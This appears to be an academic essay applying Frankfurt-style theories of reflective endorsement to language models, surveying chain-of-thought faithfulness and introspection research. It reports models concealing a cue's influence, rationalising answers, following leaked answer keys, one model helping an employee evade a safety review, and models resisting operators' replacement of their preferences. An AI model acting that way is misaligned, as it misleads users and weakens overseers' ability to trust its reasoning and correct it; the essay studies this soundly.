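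Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend ascribing beliefs and desires to language models in such undemanding terms, but urge much more caution about consciousness. They start from Alan Turing's idea that we should apply the same standards to machines as to people and animals. If a pen-pal we had never met wrote to us coherently for years and seemed to have interests of her own, we would take her to have a mind. They think it would be arbitrary to change our view just because she turned out to be a machine. We could be wrong about her, but the burden of proof is on whoever says we are.

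There are two ways to challenge the claim that a model's behaviour is evidence of a mind. One is to show that the behaviour is brittle. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers. Critics use similar failures against claims that models understand other people's minds, since small changes to a test can spoil a model's performance. The other way is to explain the behaviour by its causal history, such as how the model came to produce such text, without appealing to a mind.

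Grzankowski and his co-authors reply to the charge of brittleness that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor arithmetic. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah. Grzankowski and his co-authors conclude that neither line of argument rules out mental states in models, but this does not show that models have them.

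These replies concern what a system knows or can work out, and an inclination to defer is a harder case. Frankfurt describes an insect that keeps changing course to escape a swatting hand. The insect doesn't reason, but he calls its behaviour intelligent because it adjusts to whatever the hand does. A model that answers C when the prompt recommends C has shown only one response in one situation. Even a stable disposition isn't necessarily a desire, since sugar is disposed to dissolve in tea but doesn't want to. Before calling the model's tendency a desire to defer, we would want to see it follow professors when they favour B or D, on subjects other than medicine and under different wordings, and perhaps ask what experts think when the prompt doesn't include their view. If it followed "a professor of medicine" but ignored "a leading cardiologist", a quirk of wording would explain its answers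 better than a desire to defer.

Perhaps the inclination doesn't have to be a desire. Frankfurt's later lectures include attitudes and "dispositions to behave in certain ways" among the things people find in themselves and have to accept or reject. A man can disown his habit of interrupting people without having wanted to interrupt anyone. On this reading, the model needs only a stable tendency to follow professors, and an experimenter can show that it has one.

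It is harder to establish that the model opposes the tendency, because a volition should show itself in more than one way. The willing addict would act to bring his craving back if it faded, and the unwilling addict tries everything to overcome his. A model that opposed its own deference might ask for the patient's record before reading the professor's opinion, or warn the user that the opinion could sway its answer. One sentence in one trace isn't much evidence of such a pattern.

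The closest research is about what models protect from change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained several versions of five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each learned that it *is* its stable preferences, an idea they trace partly to Frankfurt's 1971 essay. The 1,200 dialogues for each version described what the model is and when it would cease to exist, and they removed anything that expressed a wish or a value. They then told each model that its operators proposed to replace its preferences with a different set that would do the job equally well, and asked whether it approved. The versions trained to identify with their preferences refused 24 percentage points more often than the models without this training.

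This looks something like the willing addict, who would defend his craving if it were fading. But the training dialogues identify the model with its preferences, whatever they are. Frankfurt's person takes some of his motives as his own and treats others as intruders. If his identity included every preference, he couldn't disown any of them, and the unwilling addict's craving would be as much himself as his wish to be rid of it. The researchers also acknowledge limits to their results. The models chose between stated options and never acted on anything, and the researchers trained each version only once. One of the untrained models reached a decision in just 12 of 64 test runs, which makes it an unreliable baseline. The experiment does support the claim that brief statements about the self can change which of its features a model defends when asked.

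### A stand that lasts one conversation

Suppose a model passes all these tests in one conversation. It leans towards C because of the professor, rejects that lean, and answers A as a result. The next user also mentions a professor, but the model has nothing from the earlier trace. In some products, the trace isn't kept for the next turn of the same conversation either.

For Frankfurt, this need not prevent identification. He thinks identification depends on a person's present effort to manage himself, not on how he came to be as he is. Whether a stand that comes from training can be the model's own is a further problem. On Frankfurt's account, free will consists in a unity at one time, while caring about something unifies a person over time. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb and be willing to act on that wish, yet not mind if the wish disappeared. People who care about something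 want to go on wanting it. They feel it as a lapse if they neglect the desire, and they take steps to refresh it if it fades. When we ask what someone really values, we are usually asking what they care about in this sense, so a stand in a single conversation is not enough.

Suppose a man who can't form new memories has a craving that he discovers afresh every morning and decides against for much the same reasons. It seems natural to say that he cares about being free of it, although no memory connects his decisions. His character makes him decide the same way each day, and a model's trained network could likewise make it decide the same way in each conversation. But if the model rejected deference in 60 conversations and welcomed it in 40, it would be closer to a divided person who has no settled volition.

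One difference is that a man who resists a craving for long enough may weaken it, even if he can't remember resisting. Rejecting deference a thousand times doesn't change a model's network unless its developers later train it on those conversations, so its tendency to defer is just as strong with the next professor. Frankfurt thinks people help to guide the course of their own desires by caring about things. A model in this position can reject deference again, but its earlier rejections don't make that any easier.

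How much it matters whether a model takes the same stand in every conversation depends partly on what the agent is. If the agent is the process that runs a single conversation, its stand lasts as long as it does, and it would be odd to demand more. If the agent is the network, or the dispositions the network produces, the stand has to recur. Asking the model won't settle which it is, because its answer depends on its training. Hao and Ho told models that an identical copy was running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was them. Untrained models agreed in fewer than 1% of their responses, models trained to identify with their preferences agreed in 83%, and models trained to identify with the running process never agreed. A user who wants to know what a model values usually wants to know how it will act in later conversations, and only a stand that recurs helps predict that.

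## Kinds of unfaithful reasoning and the condition each defeats

A reader learns little from a model disowning a motive in its trace if some other motive is producing the answer. Experimenters have found several ways in which a model's written reasoning differs from what drives its answer. Each casts doubt on a different condition for reflection.

The professor case is an *omission*, because the trace leaves out the opinion that changed the answer. Omission threatens the awareness condition, since a model can't accept or reject an influence it hasn't noticed.

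A model may also *switch principles* to suit its answers. Suppose a user asks whether a doctor should follow a professor whose advice conflicts with the patient's record, and the model says yes because professors have seen many more cases. In a new conversation, someone asks whether a doctor should follow the record when it conflicts with a professor's advice, and the model says yes because the record describes this particular patient. Both reasons are respectable, but no single principle gives both answers. This threatens the endorsement condition, because Korsgaard's lawyer endorses a motive by willing it as a law, and a law would have to cover both questions.

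In a *concealment*, which needn't be intentional, the influence appears in the trace but not in the answer. For example, the model writes "The professor favours C, so I'll say C" and then tells the user that C is gentler on the kidneys. Its deliberation doesn't match its *avowal*, the reasons it gives to others. The model may well have reflected, but anyone who reads only the answer will be wrong about which reason it endorsed.

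Finally, in *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes the text after it has settled on the answer, which threatens the efficacy condition. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that such reasoning can still be faithful. A model might choose C because of the professor and then say so. Its trace would be accurate even though writing it had no effect on the answer.

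Researchers who want to detect bad traces sort them differently. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception, separates fabricated reasons from omitted ones and from arguments that overemphasize one side. This section instead sorts traces to show which condition for reflection each kind defeats, and one trace can belong to several kinds. A model that slants its account of the patient's kidneys towards C may also have failed to mention the professor.

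### Opposite answers, each with a reason

To find out how often models switch principles, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked them pairs of questions whose correct answers are opposite (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). One pair, given to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked this, the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace printed in the paper, the reason given is that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

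The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other and its mistakes matched its bias on similar questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek's R1 unfaithful on 0.37% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when limited to a short trace, on only two pairs. Allowing a much longer trace raised Claude's rate slightly, because it invented reasons for its answers to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

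Arcuschin and his co-authors concede that they haven't shown what causes the pattern. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from those facts to its answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because measurements of the models' internal states suggest that the lean towards yes or no is at least partly present before the trace begins.

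Some of their examples damage endorsement more than others. In one of the most common patterns, the model changes a fact between the two traces, such as a film's release date, but keeps the principle that the film with the later date came out later. In the river case, the principle itself changes. The first trace treats hemispheres as decisive and the second treats them as irrelevant, so the model can't hold either view as a rule. The only constant across the two questions may be a lean towards "no", which nobody would endorse as a principle of geography.

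The low rates for reasoning models come from factual questions, such as those about rivers and release dates, which have little to do with values. The same design could be used for questions like the pair about professors, but it would be harder to apply. The researchers discarded any pair where giving the same answer to both questions would not be a contradiction, and questions about what someone should do seldom have exact opposites. A model that says yes to both professor questions might be assuming a different kind of conflict between professor and record in each.

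### The cue test

Most of the evidence on omission comes from an experiment that Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the experimenters arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the question they had to answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When B was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

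Later experimenters have turned this into a standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a *cue* in the prompt, a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the model's answer changed to the one the cue points to.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue, and report the share of the kept cases in which it does.

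Comparing the first two steps shows whether the cue mattered. As *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains, the ground truth comes from removing the cue and seeing whether the answer flips. The third step is necessary because a trace has nothing to acknowledge if the cue had no effect. But it also means that a result of 40% describes only the swayed answers, so it doesn't imply that 60% of all the model's traces are unfaithful.

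In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models. They used six kinds of cue with questions from MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Pan and Pan (2026), reviewing such methods in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, note that the study kept only the pairs in which adding the cue changed the answer to the one the cue suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not just omitting it for brevity.

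Even these rates are better than those of models that don't write long traces. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square beside the correct option in easy example questions, and then beside a possibly wrong option in the test question. The best model without reasoning training mentioned the square in 3% of the answers that the square had swayed, compared with 17% to 35% for three reasoning models. One of the three, a Gemini model, wrote that its own calculation supported A but that it needed to choose the marked option.

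The largest of these studies, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 of these runs, the model switched to the cued answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented the answer as depending on the cue; a passing mention was not enough. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the swayed answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not acknowledge cues noticeably more often than smaller ones.

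DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the Anthropic group's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate from a cue test therefore depends on the wording and the judge as well as the model, so only comparisons within one study are very informative.

Young also used a second method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods disagree most about the professor:

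| Cue | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | A Stanford professor believes this answer is correct | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
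| Leaked key | Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth cue, which moved the favoured answer to position A, adds no text and swayed few answers, so Young left it out of this comparison.)

For the professor, the two methods hardly agreed more often than chance would predict. The gap between 97% and 54% probably arose because almost every trace mentioned the professor, but the judge found that the conclusion rested on her opinion in only about half. A trace might read "The professor says C, but let me work it out", and then work out C. The model has then mentioned the opinion without recognising, at least in writing, that the opinion determines its answer. The awareness condition requires the agent to know its motives, so the lower figure is the relevant one, provided the judge can be trusted.

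The models were most likely to disclose the influence of the leaked key and least likely to disclose the influence of self-consistency or deference to an expert. This is a problem for reflection, because deference and consistency routinely influence people and models, and an agent that wants to know whether its values are its own has good reason to watch for them.

All of these cues are also very easy to use, since the model only has to copy a letter and can do so without writing anything about the cue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that traces can be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness" of the kind these tests find, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) takes the same view. One reason to expect this is that some problems take too many steps for a single forward pass. If a cue gave the answer only after several steps of calculation,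 the model would usually have to write them down, which would make it much harder to leave the cue's influence out of the trace. This is reassuring about complicated plans, which need working out, but less so about motives, since a model can defer to a professor without any calculation.

### Traces that contain what the answer leaves out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young returned to these runs and searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "expert". Of the 10,506 responses that gave the cue's wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the trace, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. The trace-only share varied widely between models. It was 94.7% for StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

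These percentages probably overstate how much the models hide. The models had to select one option, and many answered with a single letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never mentioned a cue in its answers, but giving only a letter isn't evidence of hiding something. The word lists also include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long medical trace for other reasons. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off some acknowledgements.

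The more than 60 individual cases that Young read are more telling. In one, Step-3.5-Flash worked through the anatomy of the lungs and concluded that A was correct. It then noted that the answer key gave C, wrote "I'll go with C", and answered "C". In another, on a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 recognised in its trace that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supports option B. Its answer nonetheless defended the cued option, D, with a theory about diluted urine that does not appear in the trace. In a third, gpt-oss-120b planned in its trace not to say that D was false, "to avoid confusion".

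The urine theory is the clearest case of concealment. It resembles a memo in which an official justifies a contract by the firm's low price, when he knows he is awarding it because the firm belongs to his friend. The official has not failed to reflect, since he knows his motive and may even have asked himself whether to act on it and decided that he would. But his memo is not evidence of what he values, except perhaps that he wants to avoid being found out.

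Concealment doesn't establish that the model endorsed the motive in its trace. Step-3.5-Flash noticed that the answer key conflicted with its own judgement, which shows more awareness than a plain omission does. But it followed the key without considering whether an answer key should count for more than anatomy. Frankfurt's wanton can also notice a desire and simply follow it. Hiding the motive doesn't show endorsement either, because people hide motives they are ashamed of as well as motives they embrace but expect others to condemn. Young suspects instead that the concealment arises because training rewards only the final answer and so encourages tidy ones.

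Most users can't see the raw trace, so they can't distinguish concealment from omission.

### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that not every omission is unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, so a trace that turns it into a linear story in ordinary language has to leave things out. On their view, a trace that omits the professor may be an accurate but incomplete account of how the model reached C.

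One study first reproduced the standard result with three small models. In every setting, at least 80% of the answers swayed by a cue came with a trace that failed the cue test. The study then ran other tests on the same traces, including one that replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The answer changed for more than 20% of the traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. So some of the traces that failed the cue test did affect the answer.

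That is a good reason not to dismiss such traces, but it concerns a different condition, efficacy. Replacing a trace with dots tests whether the text has any effect. A trace can help produce an answer and still leave out what shaped the trace. The lawyer who dislikes the director of the research institute, for example, deliberates effectively about her client's wishes while unaware of her dislike.

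Their second argument is that a model may leave out the cue in one trace and mention it in another. Let *n* be the number of sampled responses to a question that switched to the cued answer, and *c* the number of those whose trace mentions the cue. If a researcher picks *k* of the *n* at random, the chance that at least one of them mentions the cue is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that 20 responses switched and 3 of them mention the professor. With k = 1 the result is 1 − 17/20 = 0.15. With k = 4 there are 4,845 ways to choose four responses, and 2,380 of them contain no mention, so the result is 1 − 2,380/4,845, or about 0.51.

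Zaman and Srivastava took 128 samples per question and used only questions with at least 32 swayed responses, because 32 was the largest k they tried. With the professor cue, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the black squares and the metadata tags, scores barely rose as k increased. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor cue is incompleteness, which more samples can fix.

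The formula can give a high score even when few traces mention the cue, though. In the example with 20 responses, faithful@16 is above 0.99, but 17 of the 20 traces don't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava regard the steady rise with k as evidence that mentions don't happen by chance, but chance would also produce a steady rise. If a model mentioned the cue at random in 13% of its traces, sixteen samples would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The contrast between cues is better evidence against chance. These models sometimes mention a professor's recommendation but almost never mention a pattern of squares, perhaps because they learned to treat people's advice as worth acknowledging.

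How much extra samples matter for reflection depends on what the agent is. If the agent is the process that runs one conversation, a mention in the sixteenth sample doesn't make the fifteen runs that omitted it any more reflective, just as a person doesn't become aware of her motives when someone very like her notices his. If the agent is the trained network, the occasional mention shows that it can recognise the influence, although it usually doesn't. That capacity counts somewhat toward reflection, and would count for more if the model used it when the stakes were high.

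### Influences that work through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a cue's effect passes through the trace, even when the trace doesn't mention the cue. The *direct effect* is the change in the probability of the cued answer when the cue is added to the prompt but the trace is still the one the model wrote without it. The *indirect effect* is the change when the cue is left out of the prompt but the trace is replaced with the one the model wrote under its influence. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 10% when the prompt leaves out the professor's opinion and the trace was written without it. If adding the opinion to the prompt and keeping that trace raises the probability to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. If leaving the opinion out and using the trace written with it raises the probability to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

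With the professor cue, the three small models had an indirect effect distinguishable from zero on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect on some sets and smaller on others. With the metadata tags, which contain the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. In one reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, traces written under the metadata cue made the cued answer less likely.

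Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced a hint's influence sentence by sentence in *Thought Branches*. They gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. For each of 40 questions where the hint made a clear difference, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that trace, then the first two, and so on, and let it finish 100 times from each point.

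The more of the hinted trace Macar and colleagues pasted into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The reasoning was slanted too slightly for a model without the hint to spot a mistake and turn back. Models that had seen the hint also wrote "Wait", a word that often opens a correction, 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint affects small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to double-check.

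These results bear on the two explanations of the professor trace. Either her opinion led the model to give kidney function more weight, or the network settled on C at once and the medical paragraphs had no effect on the answer. In many cases the first explanation is at least partly right. Some papers define faithfulness by how the prompt influences the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the trace, and an omitted hint is the standard example of a shortcut that bypasses it. But a hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the trace, and then the problem is that the text leaves the hint out.

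### Which omissions defeat awareness

Reflection can't require an agent to list every cause of its conclusion, because no one could do it and most of the causes would be irrelevant. Barez and his co-authors, who are much more critical of traces than Zaman and Srivastava, agree that a trace need not report every internal computation. They require it to disclose all the *critical* causes, the ones that matter to the conclusion. They accept that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

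Critical causes are the right standard for predicting a model's behaviour but not quite the right one for reflection, because an influence can decide a result without being a motive. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds odd behaviour in models and tests explanations for it by editing the prompt. In one case a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline, apparently because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A human writer could be influenced by a word in this way without noticing and still know her own motives. If someone told her about the word's effect, she would not be learning of a motive that she could accept or reject.

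In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review. The researchers' system attributed this to a line in the model's standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold", though the researchers warn that such explanations may be partly wrong. A model that learned this about itself would have to decide whether an instruction to be bold is a reason to evade a safety review. An influence bears on endorsement if the agent, on noticing it, would have to accept or reject it as a reason.

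By this standard, an omission defeats awareness when the missing influence helped to produce the conclusion and is something the agent could take a stand on. The professor's opinion qualifies because deferring to experts is a policy that an agent can adopt or refuse. An answer key also qualifies. The need to compress a network's computations into prose doesn't excuse leaving out these influences, since "a professor favours C" is only four words, but it does excuse leaving out the word "hooked".

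Leaving an influence out of the trace is most serious when the agent would have rejected that influence. Researchers have found that names suggesting a candidate's race or gender sway models' hiring decisions, and that traces virtually never mention this. Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates for a job in information technology, keeping the résumé the same but changing the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The name changed how often the trace included certain remarks about the résumé, and some of these, such as that the candidate was overqualified, pushed the decision towards no. Each remark could be true and relevant, but if the model would refuse to let a candidate's name affect its decision, its endorsement of those remarks as its reasons depends on not knowing why they came up.

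Someone could object that this makes ignorance too easy to excuse, since a prejudiced employer who wouldn't care if he learned that names sway him loses nothing by not knowing. But he would still be accepting the influence as a reason, so it bears on endorsement, and he still fails the awareness condition. His ignorance does less damage to an account of his values than the fair-minded employer's does, because learning of the influence wouldn't change his stand. He values what his decisions suggest he values, and the theory should let us say so.

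A researcher can test whether an omission is serious by supplying the missing information. After Qwen3-8B rejects a candidate, the researcher could tell it that it accepts the same résumé more often under another name, if that is true, and let it decide again. If the model changes its decision, but not when given an equally long irrelevant remark, the omission concealed an influence the model doesn't endorse. Asking the model whether names should matter would be a poorer test, because almost any model will answer no, however it makes its decisions.

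The cue test misses a motive when another reason would have been enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the record and the professor both favour C, and either would have been enough. Removing the professor changes nothing, so the experimenter discards the case, yet the model may have chosen C purely out of deference. The same problem arises with the lawyer who files the will partly because she dislikes the director, if her client's wishes would have been enough. Testing each influence with the other removed can show that the model is able to act on either, but not which one it acted on when both were present.

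Nudged reasoning is also hard to fix by asking for more complete traces. A model that wrote "a professor favours C" in its trace would have mentioned the cue. To know its motives, it would also have to recognise that the professor's view led it to recall the patient's weak kidneys and skip checking her other medicines. That requires knowing what it would have recalled and checked if the professor had said nothing, which it can't learn by rereading its trace.

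## Whether models know their own motives from the inside

An agent that can't find its motives in its own text might still know them in another way. A hungry woman knows she is hungry without watching herself walk to the fridge, while other people have to go by her face, her words or some measurement of her body. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer lacks. A language model with privileged access to its tendency to defer to professors could reject that tendency even when nothing in its chain of thought revealed it.

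### Detecting, inferring and deciding

Some philosophers think that people detect their own mental states. David Armstrong, for example, compared introspection to perception and thought that one part of the mind scans another. On his view, the lawyer who dislikes the director of the research institute could notice her dislike much as she would notice a draught in the room.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we learn about ourselves much as we learn about other people, by attending to what we do and say. He thought we usually know ourselves better only because we are always there to watch and can overhear our silent speech. Peter Carruthers defends a modern version in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), arguing that people interpret themselves with the same mental equipment they use to interpret others, but so quickly that the result feels like direct knowledge. The lawyer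 might infer her dislike from the way she keeps putting off the director's calls. A model that reread its trace to work out why it was leaning towards drug C would be doing roughly what Ryle described.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starts from an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not the contents of your mind. Moran explains this by saying that your beliefs are yours to settle. Making up your mind about the war settles what you believe about it, so you can say what you believe without looking inward.

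Moran contrasts this with a patient in psychoanalysis who learns from her analyst's interpretations that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. She may accept the evidence, and the analyst may be right. But if she asks herself whether her parent wronged her by dying, she says no. Moran describes her as estranged from her anger, because she knows about it as she might know about a stranger's and can't express it as her own.

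The awareness condition requires the agent to know which motives are moving her, but not to know them in any particular way. If a colleague convinced the lawyer that she disliked the director, she would know enough to ask whether the dislike should count. So an agent can meet the condition by inference or by detection. Making up one's mind is not enough, because the lawyer can decide that her client's wishes are what matters without learning whether her dislike is also moving her.

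Privileged access is therefore not part of the condition, but it still matters because inferring a motive takes evidence. Ryle's lawyer has evidence that her colleagues lack, since only she hears her silent remarks. A researcher with the raw trace can read everything a model has written, so a model that can only infer its motives is in no better position than a careful reader.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

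In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing the predictions of two models. M1 predicts how it would behave in hypothetical situations. M2 predicts how M1 would behave, after training on records of M1's behavior. The researchers reason that if M1 still predicts its own behavior better than M2 does, it has privileged access to its own tendencies.

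M1 did do better. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour and found that its predictions changed to match, so it wasn't just repeating old facts about itself. But the models needed extra training to predict themselves, and the researchers found no privileged access on the question most like the professor case, which was whether a hint had swayed an answer.

The contests M1 won also call for caution. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that M1 might do better only because the two models learned from different data or have different biases. Similarly, a woman who assumes that everyone thinks as she does will predict herself better than her neighbour can, without any insight into herself. Training M2 on M1's record corrects for these differences only as far as the training succeeds.

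*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the other reason, which is that M1 may simply simulate itself. When asked which drug it would choose, M1 can work through the case and report the result, which M2 can't do because it is a different network.

Singh and colleagues accept that this counts as privileged access, but they deny that it shows a model representing its own states. It is closer to Moran's way of knowing, since M1 knows what it would choose by choosing. Choosing tells M1 what it would do, but not why. If M1 works through the case with the professor's opinion in the prompt, it chooses C again and gives the patient's kidneys as the reason, without learning whether the professor's opinion influenced its choice.

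In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues tested models' self-knowledge on a simpler quantity, sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had described a model that correctly judged its own temperature after writing a sentence, and had counted this as introspection. Song and colleagues disagree. They argue that a man hasn't introspected if he wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept, and concludes that he has a fever. For introspection, they require a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation.

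In one experiment, researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models shown the same sentence. But temperature is hard for a model to detect because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so it leaves no trace inside the network, as a motive such as an inclination to defer should.

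### Asking a model what swayed it

Karvonen and colleagues, whose system explains odd behaviour by editing prompts, trained models to answer yes or no to claims about what caused their own earlier responses. Each claim said that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b", so the claim that renaming the parameters would change the model's description was true.

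To test whether a model can predict itself better than another model can, the researchers used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about itself and, separately, on the same number of claims about the other, then tested it on about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Testing in both directions matters because a model that was simply the better predictor would win both times, whereas with privileged access each model should win when predicting itself.

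Karvonen and colleagues also cite a positive result from Belinda Li and colleagues (2026), who used the same pair of models on the narrower question of whether a hint had changed an answer and found that each model had an advantage in explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any inside information, which takes more data when the behaviours are more varied. If the second explanation is right, a larger training set might reverse their result.

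Their tests with hints show how much the models knew before and after training. The hints were a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, or a cue in an exam question, such as a Stanford professor's view. The researchers asked each model whether its answer would change without the hint. For comparison, they put the same question to Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that saw only the transcript. Each cell gives the share of "yes" answers when the hint had swayed the model, followed by the share when it hadn't:

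| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model said yes to almost everything, so its answers were uninformative. The large model never admitted that a user's opinion had swayed it, although the researchers had chosen 150 cases in which one had. An observer, Opus 4.8, caught about a third of them by reading the transcript. By that measure, the observer recognized what had influenced the large model's answers better than the model itself did, even after training. The comparison somewhat favors the observer on exam questions, because answers that the hint hadn't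 swayed were more often correct, which gave the observer a clue. The models also answered without writing a reasoning trace first, so a model that reasoned at length might do better.

Good self-prediction isn't enough to show that a model knows itself from the inside. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. But a model that knows what makes a film review sound negative can change its own classification without knowing anything about itself. The study had no second model for comparison.

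Singh and colleagues compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a simple classifier instead of a second model. In an earlier experiment, researchers had given a model prompts containing false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured inside the network how strongly the false answer and the model's own answer each registered. The model then had to predict those measurements, which is close to asking whether it is following the professor or the record. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of its own knowledge and 54% of the time about the strength of the false claim. The classifier, trained only on the names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The model's success is therefore no evidence that it consulted its internal states.

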